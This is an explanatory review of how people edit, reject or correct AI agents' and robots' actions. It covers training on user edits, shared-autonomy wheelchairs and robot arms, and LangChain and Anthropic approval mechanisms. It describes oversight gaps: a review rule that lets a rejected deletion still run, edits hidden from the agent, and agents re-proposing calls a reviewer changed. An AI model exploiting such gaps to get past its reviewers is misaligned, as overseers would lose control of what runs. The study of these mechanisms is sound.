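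The study also tested the common assumption that people are more likely to correct a robot as its behaviour becomes less efficient. Across 200 random splits of the data, a network that used only efficiency predicted corrections less well than the one that used all seven measures. Efficiency did matter for later corrections, so the assumption describes part of how people decide.

### Three ways to learn from edited text

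Software agents produce this kind of data as a by-product. Each saved edit contains the request, the agent's version and the user's version. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, point out that this supports three training signals:

- **Copying.** The model learns to produce the edited text.
- **Preference.** The model learns to favour the edited text over its own.
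- **Edit cost.** The model learns to write text that users change less, with the amount of editing as a negative reward.

The preference signal uses the difference between a and a′ most directly. Its loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

−log σ( β · [ log( π(a′|s) / π_ref(a′|s) ) − log( π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ) ] )

Here π(a′|s) is the probability the model now gives the edited version, and π_ref(a′|s) is the probability the original model gave it. The loss falls when training raises the probability of the edited version by a larger factor than that of the model's own version, a. σ and β have the same roles as in the headset study. The loss starts at 0.69. If β is 1 and training doubles the probability of a′ while halving that of a, it falls to 0.22.

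In the shop, each edit pairs the correct deletion with the wide one. One training step, with β and the step size both set to 1, raises correct deletions from 20% to 32% and lowers wide ones from 70% to 56%. The average reward without a reviewer rises from −5.60 to −3.45. One copying step raised it to −1.01, although step sizes are only roughly comparable across methods. Edit cost works badly here, because correcting the wrong year changes only one character. It also scores asking the owner the same as the correct command, since the reviewer edits neither.

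Misra and colleagues prove that the best training signal depends partly on how thoroughly people edit. If users have at least an 80% chance of turning any draft into the ideal text, then with enough data, copying their edits closes at least 80% of the gap between the agent's behaviour and the ideal. If the chance is 10%, the guarantee drops to 10%. Preference training does not depend on this chance, because an edited text can be better than the draft without being ideal. Both results assume that users change worse text into better text more often than the reverse.

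They tested this on summaries and emails, with one language model writing the drafts and another playing the user. The simulated user had hidden preferences, such as a respectful tone or bullet points. A thorough editor applied all of them, while a partial editor applied a random few each time. The models learned from 20,000 edited summaries or 10,000 edited emails, and were then tested with a thorough editor for 200 rounds. The table shows how much editing their drafts still needed, relative to their length, so lower is better.

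| Training | Summaries, thorough editor | Summaries, partial editor | Emails, thorough editor | Emails, partial editor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Copying | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Copying and preference in one loss | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Switching between the trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

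As the theory predicts, preference training did better than copying when the training edits were partial. With thorough edits, each method did better on one task. In one case, preference training made the summaries worse than no training did. Its models also tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, and the researchers had to cut off the repetition before scoring.

Combining the signals in one loss worked far better on summaries than either did alone, but not on emails. The last method trains the other three models separately and, during use, picks the one that has needed the least editing so far. It never came first, but its worst-case shortfall was the smallest of any method, though only negligibly smaller than that of the single combined loss. The pattern held when a different language model simulated the user in testing. The researchers did not test edit cost, because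 it was difficult to implement, and no real people took part.

### Edits to marked passages

People can also guide an edit without writing it. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), readers marked passages they liked or disliked in a model's answers and ticked reasons from a list. The model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, from left to right. Each rewrite produced a preference pair, with the new version labelled as better than the previous one.

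The readers marked an average of 4.7 disliked passages per answer, so 277 answers yielded 1,303 pairs. Marking two answers and choosing between them took 455 seconds, only 9% longer than just choosing, because the readers spent most of the time reading.

The researchers trained an eight-billion-parameter model on different kinds of pairs and had people compare the results. The scores use the Elo system from chess, in which a higher score means more wins.

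| Training data | Elo score from human judges |
|---|---|
| None | 1383 |
| Copying the fully rewritten answers | 1377 |
| Choices between two separate answers | 1465 |
| Original answer against one rewritten passage | 1525 |
| Original answer against the full rewrite | 1612 |
| Every step of the rewrite, cut to the same number of pairs | 1620 |
| Every step of the rewrite | 1634 |

On the usual Elo scale, the last method would win about 73% of comparisons with ordinary choices. The differences among the last three rows could be due to chance, so it is uncertain whether splitting a rewrite into small steps helps. The evidence that rewrites do better than ordinary choices is stronger, and even a single rewritten passage scored higher than ordinary choices.

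Small edits can cause problems with the preference loss. CH-Wang and colleagues found that training on stepwise edits with the standard loss could make the model fail badly, and chose a variant designed for similar pairs. One known danger is that the loss compares only relative changes. Suppose training cuts the correct deletion from 20% to 10% and the wide one from 70% to 7%. The loss improves because the wide deletion fell proportionally more, but the agent now does something else 83% of the time. Two commands that differ by one digit are very similar, so the shop should check that the correct command becomes more common.

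### When the overseer knows more than the agent

An edit may reflect what the overseer knows as well as what they want. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, studied medical notes that a language model drafts from recordings of appointments. They estimate that, among 30,000 notes that clinicians had edited, more than 45% contained at least one change that the model's input did not support. For example, a doctor might add a recent test result that nobody mentioned during the appointment, and a model that learns to reproduce such additions learns to invent test results.

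Their remedy divides each edit into the smallest changes that serve a single intention. A language model sorts these changes, and the program reverses those that the input does not support or that reflect one clinician's personal style. The resulting training text falls between a and a′.

Real edited notes are private, so they tested this on hospital summaries from a public database, with a language model simulating the clinicians' edits. Training on the raw edits made the summaries more like those clinicians write, but added unsupported content. Training on the filtered edits kept much of the improvement and largely avoided the unsupported content.

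Reversing an edit is safe when the edit added something, since the note is then only less complete, but it is less safe when the edit corrected a mistake. If the owner's request is ambiguous and the reviewer happens to know the date, reversing the edit would restore the wide deletion as the example to copy. The shop would do better to drop that example or replace the command with a question to the owner.

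### What the unedited part means

When the reviewer changes only the date, the rest of the command runs as the agent wrote it. The reviewer may have approved the rest, overlooked a problem in it, or noticed a problem and decided it was not worth fixing. The training signals differ in how they account for these possibilities.

| Training signal | Treatment of the unedited part |
|---|---|
| Copying | An example to imitate |
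| Edit cost | Free of faults, since it cost nothing to edit |
| Preference | Mostly ignored, because it appears in both versions |
| Weights updated after a push | Ignored, because unchanged features have a difference of zero |

A language model writes from left to right, so every word before the edit has the same probability in the original and edited versions and cancels out of the preference loss. Words after the edit follow slightly different text and may not cancel exactly. Training signals based on the difference between the two versions are therefore less likely to reinforce a mistake that the reviewer missed, but they also give the agent little credit for the parts it got right.

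The evidence that silence means approval is strongest for simple tasks that people watch closely. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people supervised the same shape-sorting robot. The robot was on course to succeed in 75% of attempts for half of them and 25% for the other half.

| Robot | Needed corrections that people missed | Successful attempts that people corrected anyway |
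|---|---|---|
| Usually succeeds | 2.8% | 9.8% |
| Usually fails | 11.3% | 2.0% |

People missed fewer of the better robot's mistakes, although the researchers had expected them to trust it and miss more. The researchers suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt.

The lack of an edit is also weaker evidence of what the overseer wants when the agent is wrong more often. Suppose the shop's reviewer misses one wide deletion in ten. With the original mix of proposals, 7 wide deletions and 20 correct ones out of every 100 commands go through unedited, so 26% of the unedited deletions are wrong. If the agent improves to proposing 10 wide deletions and 80 correct ones, only about 1% of the unedited deletions are wrong. The lack of an edit is therefore least reliable early in training, when the agent has the most to learn.

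Reviewers of text can miss far more than one mistake in ten. In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, 20 doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. The doctors came from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area, according to the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Four of the drafts contained errors. The doctors sent 35% to 45% of these faulty drafts without any edits, as Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports, and 13 to 15 of the 20 failed to deal with the errors properly.

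These figures imply that between 20% and 40% of the time, a doctor edited a faulty draft without properly fixing the error. So an edit is weak evidence that the reviewer checked everything else. Copying the whole edited command is safe only if the reviewer read all of it, which is more likely for a short database command than for a long letter.

Careful review can still catch many errors. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted notes in dentistry and wider healthcare, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But it reports that omissions may be especially hard to spot, because the reader has to notice something that isn't there.

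Other flaws survive because fixing them takes effort. In the model behind the push formula, a person who minds effort will leave small problems alone. Misra and colleagues' partial editor behaves similarly, and copying its edits barely improved the summaries. CH-Wang and colleagues found almost no agreement among readers about which passages to mark. They point out that nobody had asked the readers to mark everything, and that readers might well have endorsed each other's marks.

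The edit shows that the reviewer prefers the correct deletion to the wide one. The most important thing it leaves out, for the shop, is how asking the owner first compares with either deletion. Suppose one owner values a question at +2, as in the example, and another wants to confirm every deletion and values it at +8. A reviewer who already knows the date would make the same edit for both. For the second owner, the reviewer could reject the command and tell the agent to ask, but changing one digit is quicker.

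Preference training can make questions rarer anyway. The pairs change only the scores of the two deletions, so the score for asking stays the same. In the training step above, questions rose from 10% to 11% because the wide deletion lost more probability than the correct one gained. With further training, the correct deletion's score keeps rising until questions become rarer, even though no reviewer objected to one.

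The agent needs evidence in which asking is one of the options compared. A reviewer could tick a box labelled "should have asked" when making the edit, which would add a second preference pair with the question ranked above the wide deletion. To show that the question was also better than the correct deletion, the reviewer would have to compare those two directly. Ticking reasons added little time when readers had long answers to study, but it could feel like more of a burden to a reviewer who needs only a few seconds to fix a date.

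## Whether a small edit keeps the purpose of the action

Changing a single character in the shop's database command can either fix the mistake or defeat the owner's purpose, so the size of an edit is a poor guide to whether the action still does what it was meant to do.

One rule for editing an agent's action is to change it as little as possible, on the assumption that a similar action will serve the same purpose. Another is to infer the goal behind the action and choose whatever serves that goal best, even if the result looks very different.

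Most of the evidence comes from shared autonomy, where a person usually proposes a movement with a joystick and a machine edits it. This reversal of roles makes the question easier to study, because researchers can give the person a goal and check whether the edited movement still reaches it.

### Why each approach is attractive

A machine that changes a person's commands as little as possible needs a model of what is dangerous, but not of what the person wants. A wheelchair user may want to stop beside a friend in the middle of a room, which is unlikely to be on any list of destinations. A chair that only prevents collisions will still take them there, while one that predicts destinations may steer them towards the nearest door. People also care about being in control. *Natural Gradient Shared Control* (Oh, Wu and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier studies in which some users preferred to keep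 control even when the task took them longer.

Intervening rarely may also help people learn. *Task-Based Hybrid Shared Control for Training Through Forceful Interaction* (2019) describes a training robot that either allows a person's movement unchanged or rejects it completely. In two studies with 68 people in total, training with this robot improved skills and short-term retention more than practising without help. Because the robot never partly corrects a movement, the result supports intervening rarely more than it supports making small edits.

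Inferring a person's goal is most justified when their command gives little information about it. For example, some wheelchair users steer by sucking or blowing on a tube, called a sip-and-puff switch, that can indicate only eight directions. A user who signals a right turn would probably accept a range of right turns, so there is little reason to stay close to the exact command.

A command can also be a mistake. *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (Trautman, 2016) describes a hypothetical driver who looks up from a phone, wrongly thinks the car is about to crash and jerks the wheel towards oncoming traffic. The smallest edit that makes this command safe would still take the car to the edge of its lane. A system that assumes the driver wants to arrive safely can ignore the jerk.

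There is some evidence that people accept this kind of guidance. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Zhu and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which teams performed better when the robot could guide people towards a better goal than when it strictly followed their preference. People still trusted the guiding robot highly.

### Two safe commands that average into a crash

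Blending, which executes a weighted average of the two commands, looks like a compromise between these approaches. Suppose a wheelchair is heading for a pillar. Positions to the right are positive, and the pillar, with a margin for the width of the chair, covers everything from −0.5 to +0.5 metres. The person steers to +1 and the machine to −1. Both routes are safe, but an equal blend gives

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0

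and the chair hits the middle of the pillar.

Changing the weights doesn't help much. If the person's share of the command is α, the chair heads for 2α − 1 and hits the pillar for every α between 0.25 and 0.75. At α = 0.8, the chair passes at +0.6 with 10 centimetres to spare, compared with 50 centimetres under the person's own command. Below 0.25, the chair passes safely on the left, although the person wanted to go right.

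*Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (Trautman, 2015) uses a similar case to show that blending a person's command with a machine's can override the person, stop helping them or risk a crash. The example also counts against judging edits by their size, because an equal blend moves the person's command by 1 metre and causes a collision, whereas switching to the machine's route moves it by 2 metres and is safe.

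Trautman proves that blending is the best compromise if each party's intentions form a single bell curve around one preferred route. Multiplying two bell curves gives a third, whose peak is a weighted average of the first two peaks. But when a pillar is in the way, the machine has two good routes, one on each side. Averaging uses only the route the machine ranks higher and ignores the other, which here is the one the person wanted.

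### Keeping several routes in play

Trautman's alternative is to keep all the plausible routes and choose the one that best combines safety, efficiency and agreement with the person. In a simplified version that takes the person's command h at face value, each of the machine's routes gets a score:

score = w · exp( −(h − route)² / 2γ )

Here w is the machine's own weight for the route, based on safety and efficiency, and γ sets the system's tolerance for disagreement with the person. A route through the pillar has a w close to zero. Suppose the machine gives the left route (−1) a weight of 0.6 and the right route (+1) a weight of 0.4, and γ is 1.

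| Person steers to | Score for left (−1) | Score for right (+1) | Route chosen | Equal blend with the machine's favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.08 | 0.40 | Right | 0, hits the pillar |
| +0.3 | 0.26 | 0.31 | Right | −0.35, hits the pillar |
| 0 | 0.36 | 0.24 | Left | −0.5, touches the safety margin |

The machine goes right when the person clearly wants to go right, and even when they are on course to hit the right half of the pillar. If they steer straight at the middle, the machine's preference determines which side it takes.

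The full method also allows for the person having several possible intentions, which is useful when a poor connection interrupts the commands. It then looks for the best pair of intention and route. Three intentions and five routes make 15 pairs, but *Breaking the Human-Robot Deadlock* (Trautman, 2017) shows how to compute the combination so that the number of pairs that matter is only the smaller of the two numbers of options, here three.

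He also argues that the method makes better use of what people know. In one of his thought experiments, a car is waiting to merge into heavy traffic and rates every gap as unlikely to be safe, but the driver has made eye contact with someone who is letting them in. A simple safeguard that rejects every command the car rates as unsafe would leave it stuck. His method keeps that gap as an option, and the driver's command can lead the car to choose it.

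### What the optimality claim assumes

Trautman claims that his method is optimal for safety, efficiency and agreement, and that it will work as well as any other possible approach. The first claim is nearly true by definition, since the method chooses the option with the highest score and "optimal" means just that. His more informative result is that an average generally misses the best option when there are several good routes. He acknowledges that blending is fine when the person and the machine prefer similar routes.

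The score can also be wrong because its inputs are wrong. If the machine hasn't detected a step on the right of the pillar, it will give that route too much weight and follow the person over the step. The designer still has to choose γ. With γ at 10 instead of 1, when the person steers to +1, left scores 0.49 and right scores 0.40, so the chair overrides a safe command. In this example, the override happens whenever γ is above about 4.9. Trautman presents the method as a way to avoid hand-tuned rules, but the designer's choice of γ determines whose route the chair takes when the person and the machine differ.

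The 2015 paper reports no experiments. Ezeh, Trautman and colleagues later tested a practical version in a wheelchair simulator, in *Comparing shared control approaches for alternative interfaces*. Thirteen able-bodied people took part, and the analysis covers the ten who could finish the course with every control device. The table shows average collisions per run with the two harder devices. With an ordinary joystick, neither kind of help made a significant difference.

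| Control device | No help | Blending | Trautman's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches operated with the head | 8.6 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Sip-and-puff switch | 29.0 | 9.4 | 5.4 |

Both methods prevented most collisions, and Ezeh and colleagues judged their overall performance similar. The advantage of Trautman's method with the sip-and-puff switch is uncertain, because the results for blending varied widely between participants. In theory, his method should have been as safe as its route planner, but the planner's map was too coarse for the tightest parts of the corridor.

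The blending in this test gave the machine more weight as the chair approached an obstacle, until the machine had almost full control, whereas the pillar example used an equal blend. This weighting would avoid most of the dangerous averages, but would override the person exactly where the two disagree. It may explain why a failure that is easy to construct in theory made so little difference in the simulator.

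### The nearest safe action on the wrong side

Projection picks the safe action closest to the proposed one. This avoids Trautman's problem, because the person's +1 command is already safe and stays unchanged. But projection can fail in another way.

Suppose the obstacle is a long row of tables instead of a pillar, again covering −0.5 to +0.5. The person wants to reach a door on the right, but their hand shakes and the joystick sends the chair to −0.1.

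| Executed action | Change to the command | Safe? | Detour to the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | None | No | The chair hits the tables |
| −0.5 | 0.4 m | Yes | 10 m, around the far end of the tables |
| +0.5 | 0.6 m | Yes | None |

Projection gives −0.5 because it is the smaller change. The chair is safe but on the wrong side of the tables, and the person has to travel 10 metres further. An edit only 20 centimetres larger would have kept them on course.

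The result is also very sensitive to noise. A command of −0.01 sends the chair to −0.5 and a command of +0.01 sends it to +0.5, so a tremor of two centimetres can change which side of the room the person ends up on.

A chair could infer the goal from the last few seconds of steering, or from the fact that the person usually leaves by that door. If it is 90% sure that they want to go right, and choosing the wrong side adds 10 metres either way, the expected detour is 9 metres for going left and 1 metre for going right. But the person may have changed their mind and steered left on purpose. By going right, the chair would then have made the larger edit and taken them away from where they wanted to go. If both sides are equally likely, the expected detours are equal and the smaller edit is the sensible choice.

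### What a better distance would have to know

Projection measures how far an edit moves the joystick command, but the person cares about where they end up. On an open floor, a small edit often makes little difference to where they end up, because the chair can easily cross back. It can make a large difference when it removes a later option. If the tables were one metre long, choosing the wrong side would hardly matter, even though the commands and the distance between them would be the same.

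One way to measure the damage to an action's purpose is to ask how much worse the edited action is than the best safe action, for each goal the person might have:

expected loss = Σ b(g) · [ Q_g(s, best safe action for g) − Q_g(s, a′) ]

Here b(g) is the probability that the person has goal g, and Q_g is the action value if g is the goal. For the row of tables, this gives the detours of 9 metres and 1 metre. Computing it requires knowing what each action leads to, which goals are plausible and how hard a wrong action is to undo, whereas ordinary projection requires only a list of safe actions and a way to measure the distance between actions.

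Oh and colleagues offer a partial solution, which adjusts the person's command according to how much the robot's own recommended movement changes between nearby points. In open space, the recommendation hardly changes, so the person's command passes through almost unaltered. Near an obstacle or a target, the recommendation changes sharply, and the method stretches the command in some directions and shrinks it in others. For example, it might keep sideways motion but cut motion towards an obstacle to a fifth of its speed. With several possible targets, it averages these adjustments, weighted by how likely each target is.

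Sixteen people used a joystick to steer a simulated robot arm to a cylinder and bring it back around a pole. They tried four methods: no help, a minimal correction that only avoided the pole, blending, and the new method.

| | Blending | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 15.2 s | 12.7 s |
| Average closest distance to the pole | 6.6 cm | 7.4 cm |
| Disagreement with the person's command (cosine distance) | 0.19 | 0.07 |

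The new method was significantly faster than the other three and kept the arm further from the pole. Minimal correction departed very little from people's commands, as expected, but the arm's paths wandered. Blending often pulled the arm towards the wrong object when two stood close together, and people had to push the joystick hard the other way. This was a small pilot study in a simulator without physical collisions, but it suggests that a machine can help a person reach a goal and still follow their commands fairly closely.

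### Recent robots that infer the goal

Newer systems use more evidence about what the person wants. Genua, Tabasso and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks*, combined joystick movements with eye tracking. Their program estimates the probability b(g) that the person wants each object in a box, and measures its own uncertainty as

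Ĥ = −Σ b(g) · log b(g) / log n

where n is the number of objects. Ĥ is 1 when all the objects are equally likely and 0 when the program is certain. The person's command gets a weight of Ĥ, and the pull towards the likely objects gets 1 − Ĥ. With six objects, one at 90% and the others at 2% each, Ĥ is 0.27 and the machine has 73% of the weight.

This is still a form of blending. With the settings in the experiment, and leaving aside speed limits and obstacles, the arm aims for

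Ĥ · (the person's command) + (1 − Ĥ) · Σ b(g) · (position of g)

If the program gives two of the six objects a 50% probability each, Ĥ is 0.39, so 61% of the weight goes to a point halfway between them, where there may be nothing to pick up. This problem probably didn't last long, because the program's probability for one object reached 90% after 2.6 seconds on average.

Twenty people used the system to pick three items from a box in a set order. The researchers compared it with two earlier methods. One pulls the arm towards all the objects according to how close each one is. The other gives the person full control until the arm is near a target it was given in advance.

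| | Drawn to nearby objects | Help near a known target | Inferred goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per item | 24.7 s | 11.2 s | 4.4 s |
| Distance travelled | 2.37 m | 0.84 m | 0.47 m |
| Joystick input | 108 | 50 | 20 |
| "I felt I was in control" (out of 7) | 3.1 | 5.8 | 5.7 |
| "The robot understood my intentions" (out of 7) | 3.0 | 6.1 | 6.4 |

The new method was much faster, but people did not rate it significantly higher than the stronger of the two alternatives. The study did not test purely manual control, so it doesn't show how much the assistance helped overall. It also provides little evidence about changes of mind, because the order of the items was fixed. Because the weakest method judged goals by distance, it pulled people towards objects they did not want when the box was crowded.

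### Showing people what the machine has inferred

A person can correct a wrong guess only if they notice it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, published in June 2026, made a robot exaggerate its movements so that people could tell which object it was heading for. The program gives each movement a score for clarity:

clarity = log P(movement | inferred goal) − log P(movement | most similar other goal)

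The score is 1.1 if someone reaching for a tissue would be three times as likely to make a movement as someone reaching for the cup next to it, and 0 if both are equally likely to make it. The robot then picks a movement that is both clear and useful.

In a simulation with 20 people and two targets close together, the researchers paused each attempt halfway and asked participants which target the program had inferred. With ordinary assistance, participants were right 54% of the time, close to chance. They were right 96% of the time with moderately exaggerated movements and 99% with strongly exaggerated ones, though some found the strongest exaggeration too assertive.

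Fifteen people then used a real robot arm. With clearer movements, they used the joystick 27% less, although each attempt took 12% longer (11.1 seconds instead of 9.9). They rated the robot's behaviour 8.3 out of 10 for intuitiveness, up from 5.1. The clearer movements strayed further from the direct path, so the movements that helped people here were less efficient but made their purpose obvious.

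This study also had no comparison with manual control and used only two targets. Liu and colleagues did not test cases in which the robot was confident and wrong. They warn that clear, forceful movements could make such a mistake harder for the person to ignore.

A screen can do this too. In *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (June 2026), Belsare, Karimi and colleagues had 25 people shelve groceries and sort recycling with a robot arm. Each person tried six versions: manual control, assistance without feedback, and assistance with each of four kinds of feedback. The feedback was visual or spoken, and it gave either the robot's best guess alone or its confidence in several objects.

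All five assisted versions used the same inference program, but with every kind of feedback, its guess matched the person's real goal more of the time and changed less often. People evidently steered in ways that were easier to interpret once they could see or hear the guess. Belsare and colleagues call the second result a reduction in corrections, but they counted changes in the program's guess rather than corrections.

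Adding confidence levels did not improve the match further. In the simple task, 52% of people preferred the screen with all the confidence levels, but in the cluttered sorting task, 48% preferred a single box around the best guess. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the single box reliably increased trust, and only in the sorting task, where trust rose from 4.6 to 5.5 out of 7.

Showing the person the machine's inferred goal reduces the conflict between the two approaches, because a large edit to serve that goal is less risky if the person can object in time. This works for a robotic arm that takes ten seconds to reach a cup, but it would be little use to a driver with half a second to react.

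### Editing a few pieces of a robot's plan

*Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention* (Chan and Kao, June 2026) describes a robot arm whose commands people can edit, whereas in the studies so far a machine edits a person's command. The arm runs on a model called π0-FAST, which takes camera images and a written instruction and produces the arm's next movement as a series of 8 to 36 tokens, much as a language model writes text. The early tokens describe the broad shape of the movement and the later ones add detail.

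When a person presses an arrow key, the program converts that direction into tokens and substitutes some of them for the model's own. The model then generates the rest of the sequence from there. This is an unusually pure partial override because the model adapts the rest of its action to the edit.

The researchers placed four blocks around a bowl, told the robot to put "the block" in the bowl, and steered it towards one of the blocks. They varied how many of the first tokens they replaced. Path efficiency is the straight-line distance divided by the distance the hand travelled, so 1 is a straight path.

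| Tokens replaced | Robot took the intended block | Path efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 0.72 |
| 2 | 100% | 0.66 |
| 4 | 100% | 0.60 |
| 6 | 94% | 0.56 |

The smallest edit often didn't convey the person's intention, and the robot went to a different block. Larger edits left the model less room to refine the movement, and the hand tended to overshoot. Edits of the same size also had different effects depending on their position. When the researchers replaced two later tokens instead of the first two, the robot still put a block in the bowl, but less often the intended one.

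Small edits could also correct a misunderstanding. The model always picked the wrong object when told to fetch the green cube or the blue rectangular block. With steering, it succeeded every time on both tasks, and people supplied less than a quarter of the tokens.

Seven people then helped the robot with two household tasks. In the first, it had to put a toy banana in a drawer and close the drawer. With help, the robot's success rate rose from 10% to 72.5%, and the median time for successful attempts fell from 74 to 42 seconds. The second task was to swap two sponges using a spare plate, which takes three moves. Success rose from 16.7% to 93.8%, counting partial credit for each move. Without help, the robot never completed the swap, because the model has no memory of what it has already done.

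The study compared people's edits only with the robot acting on its own. Chan and Kao suggest that the model's share of the movement made it gentler, and that someone steering with the keyboard alone would probably have slammed the drawer. They didn't test this, so the study shows that people's edits helped the robot, but it doesn't show that keeping part of the robot's action was better than taking over.

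### Small adjustments to forecasts

Business forecasting offers much more data on small human edits. Many companies use software to predict demand and let planners adjust the results. In *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) studied more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four supply-chain companies. The adjustments improved accuracy on average in three of the four. Larger adjustments tended to improve accuracy more, while smaller ones often made the forecasts worse. Planners also did better when they lowered a forecast than when they raised it, which suggests they were too optimistic.

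A likely explanation is that planners make large changes when they have information the software lacks, such as the loss of a major customer, and small ones when a number just looks slightly off to them. The comparison with robots is loose, because a forecast has no hidden goal to preserve. Still, the forecasting example shows that a small edit isn't automatically safe, and that the reason for an edit may matter more than its size. The shop's reviewer changes only one digit, but for a specific reason, the year in the owner's request.

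## Editing a software agent's step or sending it back

The shop's reviewer changes 2025 to 2024 and runs the command. The reviewer could instead reject the command and give a reason, so that the agent writes a new one, or a second model could supply the correction.

An edit gives the reviewer exact control over what runs, but it can leave the agent with a history that doesn't match what happened. A rejection avoids that mismatch, though it helps only if the agent revises well. Several recent studies of correction in software agents test a veto with an explanation, so they provide little evidence about edits.

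### Four answers to a deletion command

LangChain's documentation, as of November 2026, includes a request much like the shop owner's, to archive the old orders and then delete them. The sample agent proposes two calls together, one to write an archive file and one to delete every order from before 2025. Both calls pause until a reviewer decides. If the owner wanted to delete only the orders from before 2024, the four possible decisions would affect the deletion as follows.

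| Decision | What runs | What the agent receives |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | The wide deletion | The result, such as the number of rows deleted |
| Edit | The correct deletion | A notice of the change, then the result |
| Reject | Nothing | An error message with the reviewer's reason |
| Respond | Nothing | The reviewer's message, presented as a successful result |

"Respond" is for tools that ask the user a question, where the user's reply is the tool's result. LangChain warns against using it to refuse an action. If the reviewer responded to the deletion with "keep the 2024 orders", the agent would receive this as the output of a successful deletion and might tell the owner that the old orders were gone.

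LangChain advises reviewers to edit conservatively because a large change may lead the model to reconsider its approach, run the tool several times or do something unexpected. This concern is about what the agent does next, whereas the reason for small edits in shared autonomy was to preserve the purpose of the current action. LangChain doesn't define a large change, and the number of characters edited wouldn't be a useful measure.

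Developers can also forbid edits for a particular tool, as the sample settings do for database commands. LangChain doesn't explain why, but a good reason is that an edited command runs immediately, so nobody checks what the reviewer typed. If the reviewer rejects the command instead, the agent writes a new one, which has to wait for another review.

The software checks the form of some edits. In LangChain's per-call mode, which pauses calls one at a time, the reviewer must keep the same tool and supply arguments of the right type. This catches a missing file name but not a wrong year or a reversed "before" sign in a database command, because the whole command is a single piece of text. In the default mode, which groups the calls, an edit can switch to a different tool, which may leave little of the agent's action.

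Some mistakes are hard to fix with an edit. In LangChain's example, the reviewer approves the archive file but rejects the deletion with the message "Archive the rows before deleting them." The steps are in the wrong order, so changing the date wouldn't help. LangChain recommends that reviewers who reject an action make clear whether the agent should give up, ask a question or try something safer.

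A badly written review rule can also cancel the reviewer's decision. Developers can have the software pause only certain calls, such as database commands that do more than read data. The software checks the rule again when the agent resumes. If the rule no longer requires a review, the software runs the tool and ignores the reviewer's answer, even a rejection. Suppose the shop reviews deletions only until 5 p.m. If the agent proposes the wide deletion at 4:59 and the reviewer corrects it at 5:01, the wide deletion still runs.

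Other toolkits offer similar choices. Qoder lets a developer approve a call with changed input or deny it with a reason, and a denial can also end the whole task. Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input* describes how to approve a Claude model's call with changes, reject it with a reason, or block it and suggest an alternative, such as compressing files instead of deleting them. Anthropic also lets developers install a program that changes calls automatically, including calls a standing rule has already approved.

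### Whether to tell the agent about the edit

An edit creates the same problem for the conversation history as for the learning record. A language model chooses its next step based on this history of requests, calls and results. After an edit, the history can contain the original call or the edited one, with or without a note about the change.

| Call in the history | Note about the edit | What could go wrong in the shop |
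|---|---|---|
| Wide deletion | No | The agent reports that it deleted the 2024 orders |
| Correct deletion | No | The agent has no sign that it made a mistake |
| Wide deletion | Yes | The agent may argue with the change or repeat its own call |
| Correct deletion | Yes | The note refers to a mistake that the history no longer shows |

In May 2026, Anthropic documented a way to edit Claude's actions silently, so that Claude sees the result but "isn't told you changed anything". Its example changes shell commands to use a restricted folder instead of the computer's shared temporary folder. Silence seems reasonable for a routine change like this because, if the program treats every command the same way, Claude can carry on as though it were using the shared folder.

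But the sample program changes only shell commands. If Claude creates a file in the shared folder with its file-writing tool and then tries to delete the file with a shell command, the command looks in the restricted folder and finds nothing, and Claude has no way of knowing why.

Not telling the agent about the edit would be worse in the shop example, because the edit changes which orders are deleted. If the agent's history shows the wide deletion followed by a successful result, it could assume the 2024 orders are gone and leave them out of a sales report. If it then moved on to old invoices, it would probably use the wrong year again.

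Putting the edited call into the history avoids the false report but can lead the model to propose the original call again. In *Agent re-attempts original tool call after HumanInTheLoopMiddleware edit decision*, LangChain user lesong36 describes an agent whose user asked it to send an email with the subject "Test" and the text "Hello". A reviewer changed the subject to "this is a test" and the text to "don't reply". The edited email went out, and the model, GPT-5-nano, then proposed the original email again.

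In the history, the edited email appeared as the model's own call. The history therefore matched what had happened but not what the user had requested, so the original email looked like unfinished work. The reviewer had asked the agent, in an attached message, to drop the original call, but that message doesn't appear in the history. Another user, hopegood, filed a separate bug report about the same problem.

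The shop's agent has less reason to repeat its call, because changing the date makes the command match the owner's request. The email edit moved the command away from what the user had asked for. If this explanation is right, a reviewer should worry less about the size of an edit than about whether it departs from the user's request. Two bug reports can't establish that, but it would be easy to test.

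Telling the model about an edit doesn't always stop it from repeating the call either. In November 2025, zhangzhefang-github (2025) proposed a fix for LangChain. The first versions added a note before the tool ran and a reminder afterwards. Some models, including Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, still tried to run the tool again, so a revised version used a stronger reminder, which told the model that the tool had "ALREADY BEEN EXECUTED SUCCESSFULLY" and that the task was complete.

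zhangzhefang-github saw no repeated calls from Llama 3.3 70B with the stronger reminder, but still recommended adding standing instructions against them. The check was informal, used a model that is now old, and included no count of attempts. The stronger reminder could also mislead an agent partway through a longer task. If the shop's agent had archived the orders but not yet deleted them, a message that the task was complete might make it stop.

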